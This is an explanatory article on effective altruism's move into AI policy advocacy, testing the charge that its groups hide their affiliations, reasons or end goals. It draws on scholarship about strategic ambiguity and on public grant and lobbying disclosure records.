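# Effective altruism in AI policy advocacy, and the charge that broadly appealing language hides its aims

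## The movement, its AI policy groups and the three claims against them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It began in Oxford around 2009 to 2011 and focused mainly on global poverty. Part of the movement later turned to artificial intelligence, and organisations funded by its donors or staffed by its members are now prominent advocates of AI regulation, especially in Washington. Critics accuse these organisations of campaigning in words almost anyone can accept, such as "safety" and "transparency", while hiding their real reasons or goals.

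### From malaria nets to AI

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the idea was to treat charity and ethics like a math problem. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* dates the name "effective altruism" to 2012, when its team and the team of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, set up the Centre for Effective Altruism; other accounts give 2011.

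The method starts with a search for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's own website, compares the money needed to save a life in rich and poor countries. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets in very poor countries save a child's life for about $5,500, so the same money saves about 180 times as many people. The comparison rests on a principle of impartiality, that a stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's. Scholars who study the movement as philanthropy, such as Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that this claim to technical expertise in ranking and measuring is central to how its members justify what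 they do.

Part of the movement came to AI by extending impartiality to future people as well as distant ones. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority today. If future people count as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then the worst events are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose the future could hold ten trillion people. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives in expectation, far more than any bednet programme could. This argument depends on whether anyone can know that a given project cuts the risk by that much, which sceptics of longtermism strongly question.

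AI fits the movement's search criteria well. *Effective altruism in depth* describes a worst case in which people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. It also counts only a few thousand researchers working to prevent this, against hundreds of thousands or more making AI stronger. If human-level AI could arrive within a decade, as many forecasters expect, the people at risk include those alive now, so a person need not be a longtermist to fear extinction.

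Forlini describes how many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI was both promising and dangerous. Others went into politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) followed the movement's first political candidate, a Democrat named Flynn who ran in a 2022 Oregon primary on economic growth and pandemic preparedness. Both issues were central to longtermism but could pass for normal campaign themes. Many Oregonians still found his focus far-fetched, and he lost.

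A few months later, in November 2022, the movement lost its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he had founded, collapsed. A jury later convicted him of fraud. He had been the public face of "earning to give", the practice of taking a high-paying job in order to donate the earnings. Puel's *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (2026) argues that the movement gave Bankman-Fried an appearance of virtue that hid his financial wrongdoing. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports an uproar over the decision of Manifund, an EA fundraising body, to hire Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Bankman-Fried's business who was also convicted of fraud.

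It is hard to tell how much lasting damage FTX did to effective altruism, because the evidence comes mostly from journalists and the movement's own leaders. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, is upbeat. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites The Economist's finding that most people familiar with effective altruism support it. That may well be true, but people who have taken the trouble to learn a movement's tenets are likely to view it more favorably than everyone else.

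### How the movement describes itself

Nobody runs effective altruism. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which holds conferences and supports hundreds of local groups. According to the AFP report *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), his organisation supports the movement without directing it. Giving What We Can's page *Centre for Effective Altruism* describes this role more strongly, as "stewarding". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader or spokesperson is a good thing, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

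The movement has no official policy platform either. Its *Frequently asked questions and common objections* mentions "a wide range of political beliefs" and treats political advocacy as one speculative way of doing good among several. But Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, though *The Effective Altruist Approach to Politics*, an essay from inside the movement, stresses a liberal support for markets and private property that sets many of them apart from others on the left.

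Effective altruism has no shared platform, which makes the charge of hidden aims harder to test. A journalist can compare a candidate's speech with the party's manifesto, but with effective altruism the comparison has to be made group by group. A forum post by one member is poor evidence of what a distantly connected organisation wants. This loose structure is also convenient for the movement, since nobody has to answer for the whole.

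Robinson also objects to equating EA with AI. He told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis right now, but that "global health and development gets much more money than AI" and has for many years. He gave no figures for this. The claim is plausible, since individual donors have sent more than $2 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, but it could become outdated. Puel relays an estimate that Anthropic, newly listed on the stock market, could steer up to $156 billion into philanthropy. The claim also does little to answer the critics, who object to the AI policy groups, not to the global health work.

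### Which organisations are "EA-linked"?

The groups that work on AI policy do different kinds of work. The most important grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its grantees, the technical safety nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Among the fellowships and training programmes, BlueDot and MATS train newcomers to AI safety, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical expertise in government offices. Think tanks such as Forethought research how to govern AI. Lobbying groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund press lawmakers on particular bills. Campaign groups address the public. One of them, the Machine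 Intelligence Research Institute, was mainly a research organisation for two decades and now puts much of its effort into warning people that AI development on its present course will end in human extinction.

Journalists and critics call many of these bodies "EA-linked". The label sounds precise, but it covers three different tests, and they produce different lists.

The broadest definition of an effective altruist covers almost anyone. *Effective altruism in depth* counts every person who applies the movement's principles as "participating in effective altruism", which would include an aid economist who has never heard the name. Counting only people who call themselves effective altruists leaves a list too short to be useful. The same introduction describes even Coefficient Giving only as a foundation "inspired by" effective altruism. People can also easily change how they describe themselves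 when a name falls out of favour, and they have had strong reason to do so since FTX collapsed.

Tracing funding gives firmer results because grants leave records, but few people would call every recipient an EA organisation. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy also became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016 and was an early backer of the campaign to build more housing in American cities.

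A list based on staff histories would be different again, with Anthropic near the top. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of the movement, considers these ties enough to call Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Scribner points out that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. The personal ties are real, but they are weak evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress.

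The tests give very different results for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks co-founded in 2022 and still directs.

- **Self-description:** it falls outside. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page speaks of "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI", and Hendrycks has denied to reporters that he belongs to the movement. He has since turned on it. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) he describes EA as "utilitarian-aligned" and argues that the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies is an "insider threat".
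- **Funding:** it falls inside. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation both gave it money.
- **Staff history:** it is a borderline case. Hendrycks went through the 80,000 Hours programme before he started the Center, but his public writing now attacks the philosophy he would have met there.

A reporter who calls the Center "EA-linked" and a spokesman who denies it could both be telling the truth, because they may mean different ties. The term is informative only when the speaker specifies which tie they mean.

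### Three claims inside one charge

The people who allege hidden aims agree on little else. Opponents of regulation, such as the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that spreads alarm to constrain American companies, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Critics focused on present harms think speculative dangers are crowding out real ones. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares the field to drone regulation by people who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones at us. Some insiders also want more candour. Abi Olvera, who came to the movement as a diplomat in 2017, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) that some colleagues convey more certainty of doom than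 they feel "to spur action".

These complaints conflict with each other. Sacks thinks the movement wants to hobble the AI industry, while *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the industry to restrain it. If Olvera is right about her colleagues, they exaggerate their fear of extinction rather than conceal it. The charge that the movement is hiding something therefore covers at least three accusations, and evidence for one may not support another.

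A hypothetical case helps distinguish the three claims. A state legislator introduces a Frontier AI Transparency Act, which would require companies that train the largest models to publish a plan for handling dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents to a state office within three days. A group called Sunlight on AI campaigns for the bill with the slogan that the public has a right to know. Most of the group's budget comes from a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. Its director privately thinks AI has a fair chance of killing everyone, and its board would like to see a licensing system one day. None of this is improper in itself, so whether Sunlight is misleading anyone depends on what it tells people.

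**Undisclosed affiliation** is the claim that advocates do not say who funds them or which movement they come from. The claim would be stronger if Sunlight left its main funder off its website, if its director testified as a "concerned parent" without mentioning the job, or if thirty groups signed a letter for the bill and twenty-five of them depended on the same grantmaker without saying so. The last case comes close to astroturfing, which means presenting a centrally funded campaign as a spontaneous popular one. Jacobin's complaint that EA money mostly circulates among EA groups would be relevant there, because a coalition looks broader than it is when its members share a funder. The claim would be weaker if Sunlight named the funder in its testimony and answered plainly when asked. A grant that appears only in the funder's online database is an in-between case, since nobody has hidden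 it but a busy legislator is unlikely to see it. A fair assessment would compare Sunlight's disclosure with that of the bill's opponents, including whether they name the companies that pay them.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". This does not mean that they hide their affiliations. Most policy work on any subject happens out of public view, and Muehlhauser made the remark on an open forum.

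Critics often make the charge against individuals too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the AI companies were gambling with human survival, news coverage presented him as a programmer frightened by his own work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) replied that Coxon had belonged to the "doomer" network long before he took the job. Even if Goertzel has the history right, it supports only the claim about affiliation. Coxon said openly that he feared extinction, and Goertzel himself calls the fear "heartfelt".

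**Undisclosed reason** is the claim that advocates argue from widely shared concerns while acting on a different one, usually extinction. Scholars call deliberately open wording of this kind strategic ambiguity. This claim is harder to test, because people can sincerely hold several reasons at once and every lobbyist leads with the one the audience likes. The best evidence would be a memo telling Sunlight's staff to keep extinction out of meetings with legislators and a leaflet about consumer rights from the same month. Without such documents, Sunlight's response to an amendment could serve as evidence. For example, the legislature might strip out everything about dangerous capabilities but keep a duty to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. If Sunlight then drops the bill overnight, the public's right to know was never its main reason. If it keeps fighting for what is left,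 the stated reason was at least a real one.

Open talk of extinction counts heavily against the claim. The Center for AI Safety may prefer the phrase "societal-scale risks" on its website, but in May 2023 it also published a statement that explicitly warned of extinction from AI, as TIME noted in a profile of Hendrycks. Anyone who looked up the organisation could have learned of this concern.

Hendrycks now makes a version of this claim about other people's underlying moral views. He argues in AI Frontiers that some utilitarians care less about human survival than about the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, and that a universe full of blissful machines might suit them as well or better. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on sharing the world with digital minds, and a distinction made at Bostrom's former institute between risks to intelligent life in general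 and risks to humans in particular. Much of his evidence is published philosophy, though, and he allows that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse human extinction. He identifies a motive that most voters would dislike, but does not show that a policy group secretly acts on it.

**Undisclosed end goal** is the claim that a modest proposal is a step toward a stronger one its backers do not mention. Reformers of every kind seek small laws now in the expectation of larger ones later. The fault, if there is one, lies in denying that they are doing so. The claim would be stronger if a strategy paper written before the Transparency Act described the bill as groundwork for licensing, while Sunlight's director assured the committee in testimony that the group wanted only reporting. A clause in the bill letting the state office widen its own powers by regulation could also support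 the claim, because it would be hard to explain if the bill's only purpose were to get plans published.

A later change of position is much weaker evidence. If Sunlight endorses licensing two years later, its staff may have planned this from the start, or they may have changed their minds after reading two years of incident reports. Only documents from the time of the first campaign can show which. Disagreement within the group about the next step also counts against the claim, because the group then has no agreed plan to conceal. And if Sunlight had written on its website before the vote that it hoped for licensing next, a legislator who backed the Transparency Act could still regret the vote but could hardly claim to have been tricked.

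## How scholars read the movement's public language

Scholars have mostly studied how effective altruists recruit members and raise money, and have written less about how they lobby. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, made the most detailed study of the movement's language. She argues that its leaders spent years talking to the public about global poverty while caring most about AI and other existential risks. If she is right, the movement has already done roughly what critics now accuse its AI policy groups of doing.

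### Two audiences for "doing good"

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's forums and websites without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 public texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them, including forum posts, strategic plans, tax forms and deleted pages recovered from web archives. She interviewed nobody because she expected members to be less candid in interviews than in what they write to each other, since the Centre for Effective Altruism advises them to consult it before they speak to journalists.

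Gleiberman concludes that newcomers and committed members use the same phrases to mean different things. Newcomers think "impartiality" is about strangers in distant countries, while committed members apply it mainly to future generations. Newcomers take "evidence and reason" to mean randomised trials of bednets, but committed members also mean rough estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. Because the phrases stay the same, a recruit can move from concern about malaria to concern about superintelligence in small steps, each of which seems to follow from the last. She calls this a "credibility bridge".

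The Centre for Effective Altruism used a funnel, a model borrowed from marketing, to describe how people become involved in the movement. Many people enter at the wide top, where they hear about poverty and animal welfare. A few reach the narrow bottom and devote their careers to the movement's priorities. The movement's researchers reported in 2017 that newcomers usually cared about poverty first and became more receptive to AI as a cause with more exposure.

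Gleiberman's case depends on passages in which insiders explained their thinking, because a funnel from introductory to advanced ideas is normal in any subject and does not prove concealment. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", recommended that the careers charity that became 80,000 Hours talk publicly about lives saved, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk later if a good opportunity came up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was instantly recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI risk charities, agreed that year that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer, whose fundraising group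 prioritised the long-term future, explained in 2018 that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

### When shared wording is honest

The term "strategic ambiguity" is older than effective altruism. Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, developed it in a 1984 article, where he argued that people in organisations often choose vague words on purpose and that this can be useful. For example, a university that promises "excellence" lets its chemists and football coaches work under one slogan without settling what the word means. Eisenberg called this "unified diversity". He also recognised that vague words help people deny later what they meant, and can protect those already in power.

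Gleiberman draws not on Eisenberg but on Michel Foucault's work on how the same wording can serve opposing ends, and on a 1939 study of propaganda that warned against "glittering generalities", words that win approval because nobody examines them. Her choice of theory affects her conclusions, because someone who starts from a study of propaganda will probably see manipulation in the phrase "doing good", where someone who starts from Eisenberg could see an ordinary way to hold a varied movement together.

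Political philosophers have thought harder about when this sort of vagueness is acceptable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people who disagree about religion and morality can share a stable political order through an "overlapping consensus", in which they endorse the same principles of justice for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which either side would abandon once it became strong enough to win.

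Rawls was writing about the basic terms of political life, but Cass Sunstein's 1995 idea of "incompletely theorised agreements" applies more easily to an ordinary bill. Sunstein noticed that judges often agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the theory behind it. He thought their silence about theory was often a virtue, because it lets them decide the case and spares the losers from hearing that their deepest beliefs are wrong. On this view, two groups can sign a joint letter without each listing all its reasons.

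Leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one. In a 1997 essay, Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't share, but only if they say openly that they are doing so. Micah Schwartzman has since defended a duty of sincerity, under which people who argue in public should believe the justifications they offer. Robert Audi goes further, arguing that people who advocate a law restricting others should have an adequate secular reason that would be enough by itself to motivate them. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier care less about the advocate's motives, because they think a law is justified if each citizen has good reasons of their own to accept it. Even on their view, an advocate may not mislead citizens about what the law does, because the citizens' reasons for accepting it would then rest on a mistake.

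These views suggest that advocates who use shared wording are building a coalition honestly if they believe the reasons they give and their allies would still join after learning the rest. Advocates are concealing their aims if they keep quiet about their other reasons because they know they would lose an ally's support by revealing them.

A coalition can be honest even when its public message leaves out one member's reason for joining. Suppose a children's charity and a group worried about human extinction campaign together for a bill that would make companies test powerful AI models before release. Their leaflet says only "Test AI before you sell it," but the group discusses extinction at length on its website, and its director raised the subject at her first meeting with the charity. She also thinks untested chatbots harm teenagers and would back the bill for that reason alone. The charity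 finds her fear of extinction far-fetched but joins because the bill covers the chatbots it worries about.

In a second hypothetical campaign, the leaflet is the same but the bill is different. The group has drafted it to cover only models trained with enormous computing power, which its staff fear could escape human control. The companion chatbots that worry the charity run on smaller models, so the bill doesn't cover them. When the charity's director asks whether it does, the group replies that the bill covers "the most powerful systems" and lets her draw the wrong conclusion. The reply is literally true, but the group is concealing the bill's scope, because it knows she would not sign if she understood. An investigator couldn't tell the two campaigns apart from the leaflet and would need the text of the bill, and then emails or the director's own account.

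### What the forum posts can prove

By this test, Utilitymonster's advice is the most serious passage in Gleiberman's collection. It pairs a public message about saving lives with a plan to move resources elsewhere later, and some supporters would surely have objected if they had read it. Vollmer's remark is less damaging. If the money his group raised went to the poverty charities that donors chose, those donors got what they paid for, whatever he would have preferred. Yudkowsky and Alexander recommended discretion, but that doesn't show that any organisation followed their advice. They also gave the advice publicly, which counts against the charge of secrecy.

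Gleiberman herself describes the AI agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and much of her evidence shows that it was stated openly. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and often become concerned about existential risk later. 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its published list of world problems since 2016. By 2019 a guide for local organisers warned that someone drawn in by poverty work could feel misled at an event about something far more speculative. These statements make a long-running deception less likely, though someone who had only read a newspaper article about bednets would not have seen them.

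Members whose focus shifted from poverty to AI disagree about whether anyone misled them. One wrote that they had "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Jan Kulveit, who now runs summer programmes that introduce young people to AI safety, was happy with the focus on the far future but uneasy about how he had learned of it. Acknowledging some exaggeration, he wrote that the movement's communications resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

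Close reading can show that two audiences take different meanings from the same phrase, but it is much less able to show that the speaker intended this. Many of the movement's teachers were themselves persuaded by the argument about poverty, which is an innocent reason to teach it first. Gleiberman's best reply is the case of Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can. In 2010 and 2011, Beckstead talked to the media about global poverty while his doctoral research dealt with existential risk. But he may well have cared about both, and Gleiberman accepts that members sincerely believe they are doing good.

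The forum posts are better evidence of intent than most texts because their writers state their aims, but they cannot show how many others agreed. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leading members and posts about outreach. That is a sensible way to find a communications strategy, but it doesn't reliably measure how common the strategy was, and she offers no count.

Gleiberman's argument also applies only indirectly to AI policy. She says she did not examine the content of the AI safety agenda. She describes a movement that emphasised poverty to donors and recruits, not legislators, while concealing its focus on AI. An organisation that lobbies for AI rules has already made its interest in AI public. Her evidence is a reason to check what such an organisation says in private, but it is not a substitute for doing so.

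Gleiberman's paper comes closest to today's campaigns in its discussion of a 2022 debate about whether to talk of "longtermism" or "existential risk". Alexander preferred "existential risk" because listeners could grasp that AI might kill them and everyone they know without first having to accept a controversial philosophy. MacAskill wanted a varied "toolkit of memes" to suit different people and settings. Gleiberman takes this as a sign that leaders choose whatever message works. That is partly fair, but MacAskill limited the toolkit to ideas that members believe, as Schwartzman's duty of sincerity requires. Alexander's advice had also reversed since 2015, from keeping quiet about AI risk to leading with it.

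The movement's writers have since become even more open. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo on the movement's forum, urges effective altruists to embrace the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of human abilities. It is hard to accuse people of hiding a priority they announce as the movement's mission, although groups that lobby for particular bills may still choose to emphasise other things.

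### The "TESCREAL" argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres make the broader accusation that a group of overlapping movements inspired the race to build AGI and inherited discriminatory ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for these movements, which are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhancing human beings, creating superhuman intelligence and spreading into space. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's summary of their paper, people building AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

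These scholars use intellectual history, tracing ideas, people and institutions from one movement to the next. This can show where a way of thinking came from, but it is weaker evidence of why a particular person supports a particular law today. Many people hold a belief without sharing the other beliefs of whoever first popularised it.

Brennan defends the movement in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, but concedes that the TESCREAL label usefully picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. However, the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. This is a serious objection to using the label in AI policy, because a legislator can't tell from it whether a lobbyist wants stricter rules or none at all.

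Torres criticises effective altruists for advising members on how to talk to journalists and for trying not to put people off. Brennan also objects to this criticism, replying that all social movements do these things. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether the movement has been candid. Gleiberman quotes a 2017 post in which Brennan complained that much introductory material used examples about poverty even when its writers donated only to Yudkowsky's institute. Brennan advised naming the cause you actually think is best and not trying to "get clever".

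### What "safety" leaves out

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a more sociological approach in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how the community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, and go to work at an AI company while following the forums. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's assumptions with them.

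This study suggests that organisations may share language without deliberate coordination. If thirty policy organisations all speak of "catastrophic risk", someone may have circulated talking points, or their staff may have read the same books. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. That influence deserves scrutiny even if nobody planned it.

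Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is unusually insular. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller mapped a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Both fields appear insular, since their researchers mostly worked with others in their own field and only fragile links joined the two.

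"Safety" has a double meaning like the one Gleiberman found in "doing good". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast a broad conception, which covers any harm from AI, with a narrow one, which covers only or mainly catastrophes. They find definitions that start broad and then focus on catastrophe. Wikipedia's article, for example, mentions preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences before adding that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. A voter may therefore support "AI safety" hoping to stop chatbots from encouraging teenagers to self-harm, when the researcher asking for that support is worried about systems that resist being switched off.

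Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue instead that talk of extinction is itself the broadly appealing language. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy to prevent it looks neutral. In their view, this "illusion of neutrality" draws attention from present harms and from contested questions about rights and power. If they are right, advocates gain from talking about extinction openly, which fits badly with the charge that they hide it.

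Müller and Spielkamp blame the arithmetic of longtermism. This is a fair criticism of anyone who lets that arithmetic override every present harm, but not everyone who fears AI relies on it. Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy spread its money across present and future causes. Müller and Spielkamp also acknowledge that their argument about which risks longtermists neglect still needs empirical research.

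Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure what AI safety research neglects. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central.

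The gap between 11% and 78% results partly from how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They assigned each paper to a single category, defining ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety research as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. A paper about racial bias in a powerful chatbot would therefore tend to count as ethics, even if its authors cared a great deal about safety. Another of their results depends less on these definitions because it concerns the words researchers chose. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. These findings don't show that safety researchers displaced ethics research, and experiments would be needed to test whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms.

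AI companies make the same distinction in the documents that set out when they will restrict a dangerous model. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The companies publish these documents, so they are hardly hiding what they mean by "safety", but few people who hear the word will read them.

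Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to using "safety" only for extinction, because this implies that police mistreatment prompted by a biased system is not a safety problem. They also find that people on both sides of the divide support many of the same policy proposals. A civil rights group and a group that fears extinction could therefore honestly back the same "AI safety" bill, though the civil rights group should first check which harms it covers.

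## Grants, lobbying and election money

Money is the easiest part of the charge to check, because American law requires charities, lobbyists and political committees to file public reports. The reports are most useful for testing the claim of undisclosed affiliation. They also have large gaps, which benefit groups on both sides of the fight over AI regulation.

### From donor to lobbyist

The largest source of money is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre. Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. Typically, Coefficient's staff recommend a nonprofit, Good Ventures pays, and the nonprofit spends the money on research, training or policy work.

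Tax law limits how the money can be spent on politics. A private foundation such as Good Ventures owes a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, while an ordinary charity, organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, may do limited lobbying. Neither may support candidates. Groups that want to lobby heavily therefore often set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and do some election work. Super PACs exist to influence elections and may raise and spend unlimited sums, but may not give money to candidates.

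Each kind of body has different disclosure duties:

| Who holds the money | What the public can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Its grants, investments and large donors | Anything since its last annual return, which may be over a year old |
| Individual or private company | Gifts to political committees, and whatever else the giver chooses to publish | Most other gifts |
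| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Income, spending, larger grants to other groups, and lobbying costs | Donors' names |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Much the same as for a charity | Most donors' names, which the group no longer has to report even to the tax authorities |
| Lobbyist | The client, quarterly spending, and the bills and issues involved | Whether the client supports or opposes a bill, and usually who funds the client |
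| Super PAC | Everyone who gives more than $200 in a year | Who funded a donor that is itself a nonprofit |

Grants are therefore much easier to trace from the foundation's records than from the recipient's. The tax return of the technical lab Redwood Research, for example, does not include its donors' names. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the series *Inside the Black Box*, instead takes this information from Open Philanthropy's grants database, which shows about $25 million in past funding for Redwood.

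The hypothetical group Sunlight on AI could therefore obey all these rules without naming its main funder in its lobbying reports. Because the law requires so little disclosure, complying with it is weak evidence of candour.

Donors can stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4). Public First, the main election group on the pro-regulation side, is a 501(c)(4) that plans to support candidates from both parties through two super PACs. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Anthropic gave it $20 million and that it does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic announced its gift, but another donor could have given the same amount anonymously. Super PACs must report gifts made directly to them. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports one such gift, $1 million that Dario Amodei gave in his own name to Public First's side of the campaign.

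### What the billion-dollar totals count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has produced the best-known maps of AI safety funding. Fortune (2025) describes one that includes hundreds of entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs. Her October 2026 map shows about $2.879 billion in funding, about $2.034 billion of it from Coefficient Giving.

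Weiss-Blatt's totals depend heavily on what she includes. Two earlier summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. In a post saved on *Test Information Space*, she then pointed out that both had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The money came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. It is reasonable to count the gift as a resource, but it is money received, whereas a Coefficient grant is money paid out. If the institute gives $10 million of it to a university lab, a map that includes both the gift and the grant counts that $10 million twice. The October map runs this risk because it combines past grants with transfers between organisations.

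Weiss-Blatt's $2.034 billion figure also includes projections. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. These add up to about $1.5 billion, but two-thirds of that is for 2026, which had not ended when Weiss-Blatt published her map. Some commitments also span several years, including Redwood's latest award of more than $70 million over two years and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three. Her figure is therefore a believable estimate of what Coefficient has spent and promised on AI, but too high for what it has already spent.

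Much of this money has little to do with lobbying. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. These grants and the awards to Redwood and Epoch total about $308 million for research and data. Research can influence policy, and a think tank can argue for licensing AI companies without doing anything the tax code counts as lobbying. But treating all $308 million as a campaign budget would overstate spending on advocacy, because the total includes mathematicians' salaries.

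Coefficient's published totals combine several kinds of work, with no separate figure for policy, though it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. "Fieldbuilding" is especially hard to classify because it can cover anything from introductory courses to fellowships in government. A critic who wants to know what Coefficient spends on policy has to go through its grants one at a time.

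The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine* in April 2026. The total combines $5.9 billion that donors have "deployed" with $37.8 billion that they have pledged but not yet given, so pledges make up about 86% of it.

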